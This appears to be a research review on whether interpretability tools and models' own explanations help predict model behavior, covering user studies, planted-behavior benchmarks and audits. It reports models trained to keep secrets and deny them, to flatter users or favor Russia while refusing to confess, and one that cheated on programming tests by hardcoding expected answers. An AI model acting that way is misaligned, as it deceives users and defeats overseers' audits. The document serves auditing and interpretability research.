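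One film review shows that an explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict a model's output. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive output likely, but the edited review lacked that word, so the rule didn't apply. LIME gave the three words such small weights that a reader would have expected no change. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after people saw the explanations.

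Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. The combined explanations averaged 5.1 on census records, the second-highest rating for that data, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may still be weakly linked to accuracy, but they are not enough to show whether an explanation helps people predict.

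### People who could query the model

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn from, and some of the students said they had trouble remembering them. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people much more practice in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They hired 173 crowdworkers to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People spot fake reviews with only about 60% accuracy, so the workers had few firm opinions of their own to confuse with the model's classifications.

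After each prediction, the workers edited the review to make the model less confident in its answer, and watched the confidence change as they typed. In 90 minutes they worked through 30 reviews and saw the model's response to about 225 different texts. On 20 of the reviews, most groups also saw highlights on words that had influenced the model, while a control group saw none.

None of the explanations reliably improved predictions. For BERT, the control group was right 57.1% of the time, and the groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. The other model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. Researchers often call such models interpretable, and the highlights showed the actual weights. Accuracy was 53.1% without the highlights and 54.5% with them, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

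This is stronger evidence against the explanations than the null results from Hase and Bansal, because the workers could test any idea they had about the model. It also shows that a complete and correct account of a model can be of little use to someone who has to add up a hundred small weights. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people could predict a linear model of property prices when it had two inputs, but not when it had eight. However, the workers had to predict before they saw the highlights for each review, so the experiment tested what they had learned from earlier explanations rather than whether an explanation helps while it is visible.

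Some explanations did help people edit reviews to change BERT's answer. The most successful came from a simple "student" model, which Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's outputs on 13,700 other hotel reviews. They showed one group the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each answer, along with highlights based on its weights. On test reviews, without these aids, that group reversed BERT's answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the control group. To do this, the workers needed to know which words pushed BERT toward "fake", but not how all the words in a review combined to produce its answer.

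Integrated gradients, a method that uses BERT's internals, helped people edit only while the highlights were visible. Once the highlights were removed, the group reversed 13.6% of BERT's answers, about the same as the control group. So the most useful explanation needed only black-box access, and was a list of words that an attentive user might in principle have compiled. The control group's results suggest that 90 minutes of practice isn't enough to compile one.

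### Explanations in a model's own words

Users can also ask a chatbot to explain itself. The explanation is part of the chatbot's output, so it isn't strictly an interpretability tool, but it takes almost no effort to get and any user can read it. An interpretability tool should therefore help people predict the chatbot's behavior at least as well as these explanations do.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues proposed two measures for a model's explanations of its own answers. Precision is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers as its explanation would lead a reader to expect. Generality is the variety of follow-up questions the explanation covers.

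Their main example begins with the question of whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. Suppose the follow-up questions are:

1. Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?
2. Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?
3. Do Moroccans commonly eat ham?

A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer yes, yes and no, but it answered no to the question about pork belly. If it answered the other two as expected, the explanation's precision would be 2/3, or 67%. A question about Moroccan football wouldn't count, because the explanation has no bearing on the answer.

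Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One way to measure similarity is to ignore common words such as "is" and "to", then divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair. The first two questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six different words, so their similarity is 0.5. Neither shares a word with the third, so the average over the three pairs is 0.17 and the generality is 0.83.

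Precision averaged about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. It had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, which agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding about ratings. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more useful for predicting its behavior.

It is hard to tell how good 80% is, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a person who ignored the explanations but knew the right answers might have predicted the models nearly as well. The content of an explanation does matter, though. When Chen and colleagues made models argue for the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

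Hong and Roth included the missing baseline by having their 28 volunteers make predictions both before and after reading GPT-4's explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each of seven types, that is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because the volunteers always saw the explanation second, some of this increase may have come from having already thought about the question.

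The volunteers' written reasons help explain the small gain. An explanation helped when it contained a rule that also settled the new question. One volunteer read that some American pupils qualify for free or cheaper school lunches, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. Sometimes explanations misled volunteers who had been right before reading them. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

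### A more favorable result

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from data about subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and income. In a typical pair, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. The predictor then had to say what the model would decide about a patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age.

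Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest gain possible. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or 35%.

The predictors in this study were five language models, and no people took part. This is probably the main reason its result differs so much from Hong and Roth's. In Hong and Roth's experiment, language models also seemed to gain much more than the volunteers, although part of that difference came from the scoring. A language model can compare every detail of a long explanation with the new case, while a volunteer may skim it.

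Explanations also reduced a common error among the predictor models, which too often assumed that a small change to a case would change the decision. When the decision stayed the same, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers did the opposite and assumed that GPT-4 would answer the new question as it had answered the old one. An explanation that mostly leads people to expect no change is of little use to someone who already expects none.

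The tasks differed too. An explanation of a diagnosis usually names the factors that mattered, and the new patient differs in one or two of them. This is similar to when explanations helped the volunteers most. When Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with cases that differed in more respects, its explanations closed less of the gap. Many of Hong and Roth's questions changed an assumption or introduced a new fact, and their results concern GPT-4, a much older model. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Both found a positive effect, but only Mayne and colleagues found a large one, and that large effect has not been shown in people.

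Much of the gain also didn't depend on the explanation coming from the model being predicted. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5, that had reached the same decision. For the GPT-5 models, these substitutes closed 31.7% of the gap to perfect prediction, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The difference was smaller for the four other families. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine tenths of the benefit came from a sensible account of how such a case might be decided, which another model could provide.

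*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern when GPT-5 mini predicted other models' answers to questions about short passages. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24 points and predictions of other models by about 18. Seeing the most influential sentence in the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but seeing only the most influential word did not help. A tool that only scores individual words may therefore correctly identify what influences a model without helping its reader predict the model's answers.

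Averages can also hide misleading explanations. For between 6% and 15% of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again, and would have missed that it spared the women both times.

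### Trust without understanding

Professionals can be misled by explanations too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much each fact about a person affects the prediction. The data and the tasks contained six common problems for them to notice. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced an odd spike at that age in the charts.

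On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 noticed the one with age. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and had no idea why it was there, but decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Others trusted a tool because it was popular, without knowing what its numbers meant.

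Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. The altered charts looked just as professional as the correct ones. People who saw them were less confident in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did and were no more likely to voice suspicions about the tool. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model above neutral for readiness to deploy.

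Neither part of this study asked anyone to predict the model's outputs, so it doesn't measure whether explanations improve predictions. But it shows why a tool's popularity with experts is weak evidence that it works. Prediction experiments would also be more useful if they included false explanations as a placebo. If people improve as much with a false explanation as with a real one, the improvement must come from something other than the real explanation's content, such as taking a second look at the question.

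### Older methods and newcomers

These results provide little evidence about the newest interpretability tools. LIME and Anchor change inputs and observe outputs, so they need only black-box access, and a model's own explanation is ordinary output. Integrated gradients is the clearest exception, but Arora and colleagues tested it on BERT, which dates from 2018. No one in these experiments saw sparse autoencoder features, a circuit diagram or an activation oracle's answers. Such tools might help people more than the older methods did, but they could also have the same problems, since many of them produce lists of features or fluent paragraphs.

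The participants were also new to the models they were predicting. Hase and Bansal's students had seen 16 examples. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to work out what each explanation implied, so any knowledge of GPT-4's usual behavior was irrelevant to their task. The crowdworkers who edited hotel reviews were the closest to experienced users, with an hour and a half on one model.

It isn't clear whether experienced users would gain more or less from explanations than other people. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the two predictors that did best without explanations gained about 5 points from them, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Experienced users may also start with better predictions and have less to gain. But Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists with more experience were less inclined to approve a model based on nonsensical charts. Someone who knows a model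 well might be able to tell good explanations from bad ones, and so make better use of a tool that is only sometimes right.

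## Tests on models with planted behavior

Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary chatbot gives up the answer "Canberra", so researchers can't check whether a tool has found the reason. They can avoid this problem by planting a behavior, which means deliberately training a rule, a habit or a secret into a model. They then know the right answer and can measure how much a tool helps someone find it. Researchers have tested several of the newer tools this way, usually with language models instead of people reading the tools' output.

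### A hidden rule for buying cars

In April 2026 Zhong and colleagues released Pando, a set of 720 small models, each with its own hidden rule for answering yes or no. A third of them answer whether to buy a car, and the rest answer whether to choose a movie or whether a request violates a policy. Every car description covers the same ten fields. A typical car is a new black 2020 BMW that has 300 horsepower, all-wheel drive, five seats and a leather interior, gets 30 miles per gallon and costs $50,000.

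The test has four steps:

1. A program draws a random decision tree, a branching series of questions about one to four of the ten fields.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 descriptions and the tree's answers. They keep only copies that follow the tree more than 95% of the time on new descriptions.
3. GPT-5.1 sees ten cars with the copy's decisions, either alone or with one tool's output for the same ten cars. It writes down the rule that the copy seems to follow.
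4. GPT-4.1 applies the written rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share of the copy's decisions that it predicts correctly.

Only the tool's output changes from one predictor to the next, so the difference in score is the tool's uplift.

One copy decided by mpg alone. Among the ten examples, it rejected six cars that got at least 35 mpg and accepted four that got at most 30. GPT-5.1, which also had scores from relevance patching, concluded that the copy buys any car with 32 mpg or less, and this rule predicted 97% of the other decisions. The rule probably missed the rest because ten cars can't show exactly where between 30 and 35 the cutoff lies. Rules with more fields are much harder to infer. Another copy used color, horsepower and drivetrain, but GPT-5.1 overlooked horsepower and got 75% right.

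### When asking the model is enough

An interpretability tool can seem to reveal something about a model's internals when the same information was available by asking the model a simple question. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. For example, a diagram of a chatbot's internals might suggest that the chatbot backs down whenever a user sounds confident. If the chatbot gives the same reason when someone asks, the diagram has added nothing.

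To control for this, the researchers trained the models in three ways. Some learned to give only a yes or no. Others learned to add the true reason, such as "yes, because the mpg is 25". The rest learned to add a misleading reason from a second decision tree that used entirely different fields, so a model that decided by mpg might cite the color. To get a model's reason, the researchers started its reply with its own decision and the word "because", then let it continue.

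They also proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

*A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *D* is the set of ten examples, *V* is the model's own explanation, *W* is the tool's output, *X* is a new car and *Y* is the model's decision about it. *A* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the material in parentheses. *I* measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new car. The tool can't raise the best possible accuracy by more than the square root of half the new information it supplies, so the gain is zero if it supplies nothing new. If it supplies 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

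The proof starts from the fact that an ideal predictor always picks the more likely answer. If the answer for a car has a 70% chance of being yes, the predictor says yes and is right 70% of the time. A tool's output helps by shifting that probability, perhaps to 90%, and accuracy can't rise by more than the probability shifts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then sets a limit on the average shift that depends on how much new information the output provides.

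The limit applies only to ideal predictors. GPT-5.1 or a person might overlook a pattern in the ten examples, so a tool that points it out could help them even if its output contains no new information. In the Canberra case, a long-time user's remembered conversations would count as part of *D*. If those conversations are enough to determine what the chatbot will do, no tool can improve the predictions of someone who uses them perfectly, but it could still help a user who remembers them badly.

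### Which tools helped

The table shows the percentage of decisions each method predicted correctly, averaged over cars, movies and policy questions. The methods in the last two rows use no language model.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
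| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Decision on the most similar car | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any tool when they had learned to answer truthfully, but worse than relying on the examples alone when they had learned to mislead. Relevance patching was the best method when the models had learned to mislead and when they gave no explanation. With no explanation, it produced a gain of 4.7 points, while sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing all scored less than two points below the examples alone. Each average has a margin of error of about two points, so these three tools may have been useless rather than harmful.

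In the vote over decision trees, a program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten decisions, and lets the rest vote on each new car. The program doesn't look inside the model, but it beat every tool except the two gradient methods when there was no explanation. With misleading explanations, it also beat plain gradients and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it searched only decision trees, while GPT-5.1 had no such hint and had to consider rules of every kind. So part of what relevance patching provided could also have come from a good guess about the form of the rule.

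The uplift also depended on how hard the rule was. With two-field rules and no explanation, relevance patching raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. With four-field rules, every method scored between about 57% and 61%. A four-field tree contains 15 questions, each of which can have its own cutoff, so ten examples leave most of the tree unknown. Relevance patching still helped GPT-5.1 name the right fields in these rules. On a measure that rewards right fields and penalizes wrong ones, GPT-5.1 scored 57% with relevance patching and 34% with the examples alone.

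Experience with the original Gemma would help little here, because the rules are random. Someone familiar with its usual advice might even do worse, by expecting the copy to favor efficient cars when it buys only inefficient ones. Experience with the particular copy would help much more. With only three examples, relevance patching beat the examples alone by about 10 points where the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, but the gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50. A user who had seen hundreds of decisions would probably gain even less from relevance patching.

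Users can also choose what to ask, which Pando's predictors could not. To find a rule that depends on one field, a user could describe a car with every number at its minimum, change one field at a time until the decision flips, and then repeatedly halve the range that contains the cutoff. For mpg, which runs from 10 to 60, this takes at most 17 questions and finds the exact cutoff. Pando therefore measures how much a tool helps a newcomer who has seen a few random examples, rather than an experienced user.

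### Why gradients helped

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that the methods gave to five of the car fields, such as color and brand. A useful method should give color a high score when the hidden rule uses color and a low score when it doesn't. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients, and at most about 2% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders.

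The field being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so color received much the same score whether or not it affected the decision. The sparse autoencoders had a similar problem. When a car was a BMW, features with labels such as "references to the BMW brand" became active. Such a label can correctly describe what the model represents, but it doesn't show whether the brand affects the decision. Gradients are closer to what the predictor needs because they measure each word's effect on the decision.

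Pando also suits gradients unusually well. Each possible cause is a labeled item in the text, so a researcher can add up the scores of its words. But in the Canberra conversation, the cause might be the user's hesitant tone, which no single word conveys. The sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing were also at a disadvantage because their features came from the original Gemma rather than the fine-tuned copies. Zhong and colleagues tried adding general text to the training to keep the copies closer to the original, but these tools still did no better than the examples alone.

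Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to make better use of the same tools. It tested 78 variants. The best one combined relevance patching with the model's own reasons and a list of simple candidate rules, and raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7%. The agent also tried sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and the logit lens, but discarded them all.

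### Secrets and hidden habits

Tools have done better in audits, where the task is to discover what researchers have planted rather than to predict particular outputs. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret without admitting it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third follows instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but won't reveal them.

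A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without a tool's output. On ordinary questions, both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the useful information came from the planted secrets by taking the same readings from the original models, which had none. Those readings didn't help, except slightly with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

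Simple tricks that required no access to the model's internals worked even better. The researchers asked for the secret directly and started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". When the model continued from there, the auditor was right more than 90% of the time about gender and the coded instructions. The secret word was much harder to extract with any method. Under direct questioning, the model could refuse without using its secret, so its activations often contained little for a tool to find.

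Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person might uncover these secrets in a longer conversation. A user who asked about clothes, health and hobbies would soon notice that all the advice suited a woman. The auditor's difficulty came partly from seeing only one exchange, a restriction experienced users don't have.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave their auditor much more freedom. They planted 14 habits in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, which made 56 models. The habits include flattering users, agreeing with users who are wrong, and subtly favoring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model at length before making ten guesses about its habit, and succeeded if any guess was right.

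With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this tool, another language model wrote many fragments of text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Interpretability tools helped with only some of the models. When the models had learned their habit from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference when the habit came from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone.

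Some individual gains were large. One model had a habit of expressing skepticism about specific laws regulating AI. In one version of this model, chat alone revealed the habit in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, and activation oracles in 14. But two of the black-box tools each revealed it in 15.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the best black-box tools could generate new prompts in response to the auditor's hints, while the sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles were always applied to the same 50 general prompts. Better prompts might have made the interpretability tools more useful. The auditor also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which an experienced programmer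 might have recognized as a clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap.

How much an ordinary user would notice depends on the habit. The auditor discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, so a regular user would probably notice it too. It discovered the habit of agreeing with mistaken users, which is close to the behavior in the Canberra conversation, in only 17 of 64 runs. This rose to 41 when it could read transcripts from an automated system that held many longer conversations with the model. A daily user who sometimes argues with a chatbot has had conversations like that, whereas an auditor who asks general questions may never trigger the habit. But another of the 14 habits was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers,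 and a user who never claimed to be one wouldn't discover it even after years of use.

Users can miss some behaviors even when they encounter them constantly. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained model organisms, which are models with planted behaviors, to let a patient's race, gender or age bias their medical answers. One kind favored aggressive treatment for young patients. A doctor who used it every day would see one patient at a time, and each recommendation might look reasonable. To expose the bias, the doctor would have to enter the same case again with a different age, which someone new to the model could do just as well.

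In the audits by Wang and colleagues, three interpretability tools helped the auditor discover the racial bias, but one of them, honesty steering, made it less successful at discovering the age bias. Honesty steering changes a model's activations to make it more candid. Without tools, the auditor did best when the model's written reasoning often mentioned the patient characteristic behind the bias. So the elicitation confounder applies to audits too, since a model that writes down its real reasons leaves little for a tool to add.

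### How training changes the result

A planted behavior may be unusually easy to find inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. The researchers gave both versions the same 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and calculated the average difference between the two versions' activations on the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its difference translated into words such as "culinary", and when the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about baking instead.

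GPT-5 used this information to work out the subject of each model's training. It identified at least the broad subject for 82% of the models from the information alone, and for 91% when it also asked each model five questions. Without the information, it managed only 39%, even with 50 questions. This lead over black-box methods is much bigger than any tool had in Pando.

However, Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting. Because all the training examples shared a subject, the model came to represent that subject even when processing unrelated text. Removing this constant signal made the three models they tested worse at predicting their training text, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. Ordinary chat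 training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. This may help explain why tools that succeed on planted behavior have not yet improved predictions of behavior that nobody planted.

Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft. Their models with a secret word had learned from a narrow set of examples, and the interpretability tools seemed far more effective than they should have been. For the later version, the researchers added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one.

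However, adding unrelated data is not a reliable solution. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so the versions showed it about equally often. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

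The training method mattered much more. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in those that had learned it by imitating another model's replies. Quirks were also usually hard to find when Szablewski and colleagues built them into one of the original model's own training stages, which is closer to how a commercial chatbot might acquire a habit. The best results generally required comparing the model with the original, and people outside an AI company often have no suitable earlier version.

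Training can also put tools at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Pando's car models with a gentler method. The released versions had become worse at ordinary chat, and a language model could tell their step-by-step reasoning from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time, versus about 55% for the retrained versions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from training may have made the logit lens look worse in Pando than it would on an undamaged model.

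Wang and colleagues also found that a single result can be very noisy. They ran relevance patching five times on the same three-field model, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% because GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule almost every time. Pando's averages cover 240 models in each condition, which smooths out much of this noise, but a contest between a tool and a person on only one or two models would still be noisy.

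Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirks in models in different ways, and the tools' chances of finding a quirk depended heavily on the method. The versions of a quirk appear about equally often in conversation, so a person who chatted with the models about food would have roughly the same chance of noticing a preference for Italian dishes in each. A researcher could therefore make either the tool or the experienced user look better in a contest by choosing how to plant the behavior.

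## Tests on behavior nobody planted

An easy way to find out why a model did something is to edit the prompt and see whether it does the same thing again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this method in CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) and ran it on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations with chatbots. This gave them a large collection of questions about ordinary model behavior, with answers from experiments. Nobody trained these behaviors into the models on purpose, so a tool can't succeed by detecting the traces left by narrow training.

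### A mistake about random numbers

In one of these conversations, Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function has two misleadingly named parameters, max and min. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) can return any whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it returns 2 to 9.

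CHIVE investigates a behavior like this in four stages:

1. Sample: the target model answers the same prompt 30 times. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of its 30 replies.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and rates how unexpected the behavior is, from 1 to 5. A behavior goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of replies. Opus also writes a yes/no question that detects the behavior in a single reply, and this question stays the same from then on.
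3. Investigate: Opus runs about 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies, and counts how many of them still show the behavior.
4. Verify: Opus, acting as a separate judge, scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Only investigations that average at least 8 over five such scores enter the evaluation.

Renaming the parameters to a and b, with no other change, cut Gemma's errors from 26 of 30 replies to 1. The error rate was about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower" and about 20% with "range" and "offset". Changing only one of the two original names also removed most of the errors. Opus concluded that the original pair of names had led Gemma to expect an ordinary range, even though Gemma often traced the arithmetic correctly before summarizing it wrongly.

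Other experiments ruled out other explanations for the mistake. Gemma made it just as often when it saw the function without the rest of the script. A comment that explained what the parameters really did lowered the error rate only from 87% to 73%. A programmer who knew Gemma well might have suspected the names at once, but would probably have expected the comment to help more.

### Turning experiments into questions

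Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the explanations, because many of the explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes. They take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and they discard the claims in between.

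The wide gap makes it unlikely that chance will produce a wrong label. If a behavior occurs half the time, two batches of 30 replies to the same prompt will often differ by about 13 points, but almost never by 50. Renaming the parameters to a and b moved Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so the claim about renaming is true. A claim about adding the comment would be false, because the rate moved by only about 13 points. In the Canberra conversation, shortening the objection lowered the rate of backing down from 24 in 30 to 6 in 30, so the claim would be true.

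The false claims come from explanations that Opus picked as promising enough to test, so a predictor can't score well just by rejecting silly claims.

Filters then removed claims with a vague cause, claims whose result didn't hold up when another agent repeated the edit, and claims based on edits that changed several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues saw little point in asking anyone to predict changes that happen for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims passed the filters. Qwen3.5-397B, the most capable of the three target models, had the fewest claims left, 1,076, because less of its unexpected behavior had a concrete cause. Stringham and colleagues found something similar when they looked for teachable patterns in GPT-4o's mistakes.

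### Three tools and no uplift

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also query the target model's activations up to five times. With an activation oracle, it could ask any question about a chosen passage. With the natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or the sparse autoencoder (SAE), it chose up to 32 tokens per query. The NLA returned a description of each token's activation, and the SAE returned the labels of each token's 15 most active features.

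The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on the 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues varied how many queries Opus could make and how many tokens it could inspect. Opus's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across these settings, and every margin of error included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night searching for better instructions and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of claims before filtering.

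Many of the experiments on people's predictions were too small to rule out a useful gain. This experiment had enough claims to rule out all but a very small gain, at least for Opus and these three tools.

It also made no difference whether the target model reasoned in writing before it answered. The written reasoning probably made the transcript more informative, since the transcript-only AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.87 with it and 0.81 in the main test. But the reasoning can also mislead. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and reasoned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when Opus moved it to the end, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

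### The missing link between cause and effect

The tools changed the predictors' answers. Each tool led Opus to reverse its yes/no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most reversals were toward "this edit won't matter". With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy about two points lower.

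Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their output seldom connects a cause with its effect. The output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior in question. But when they searched the NLA's descriptions, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the conversation, instead of just the ones Opus had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%.

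Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, they predicted the right label with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the transcript-only forecast improved it by 0.001, so they seem to have repeated what a careful reader could already see in the transcript. The sparse autoencoders in Pando had a similar problem.

Two cases from earlier runs show how the same tool can help or mislead. In the first, someone asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and it recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required the chatbot to answer in natural language. From the transcript alone, Opus put the chance at 50%. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned that MiniLM can't generate text, so Opus reasoned that the new requirement would not remind Gemma of the problem and lowered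 its estimate to 25%. Gemma did not change its recommendation.

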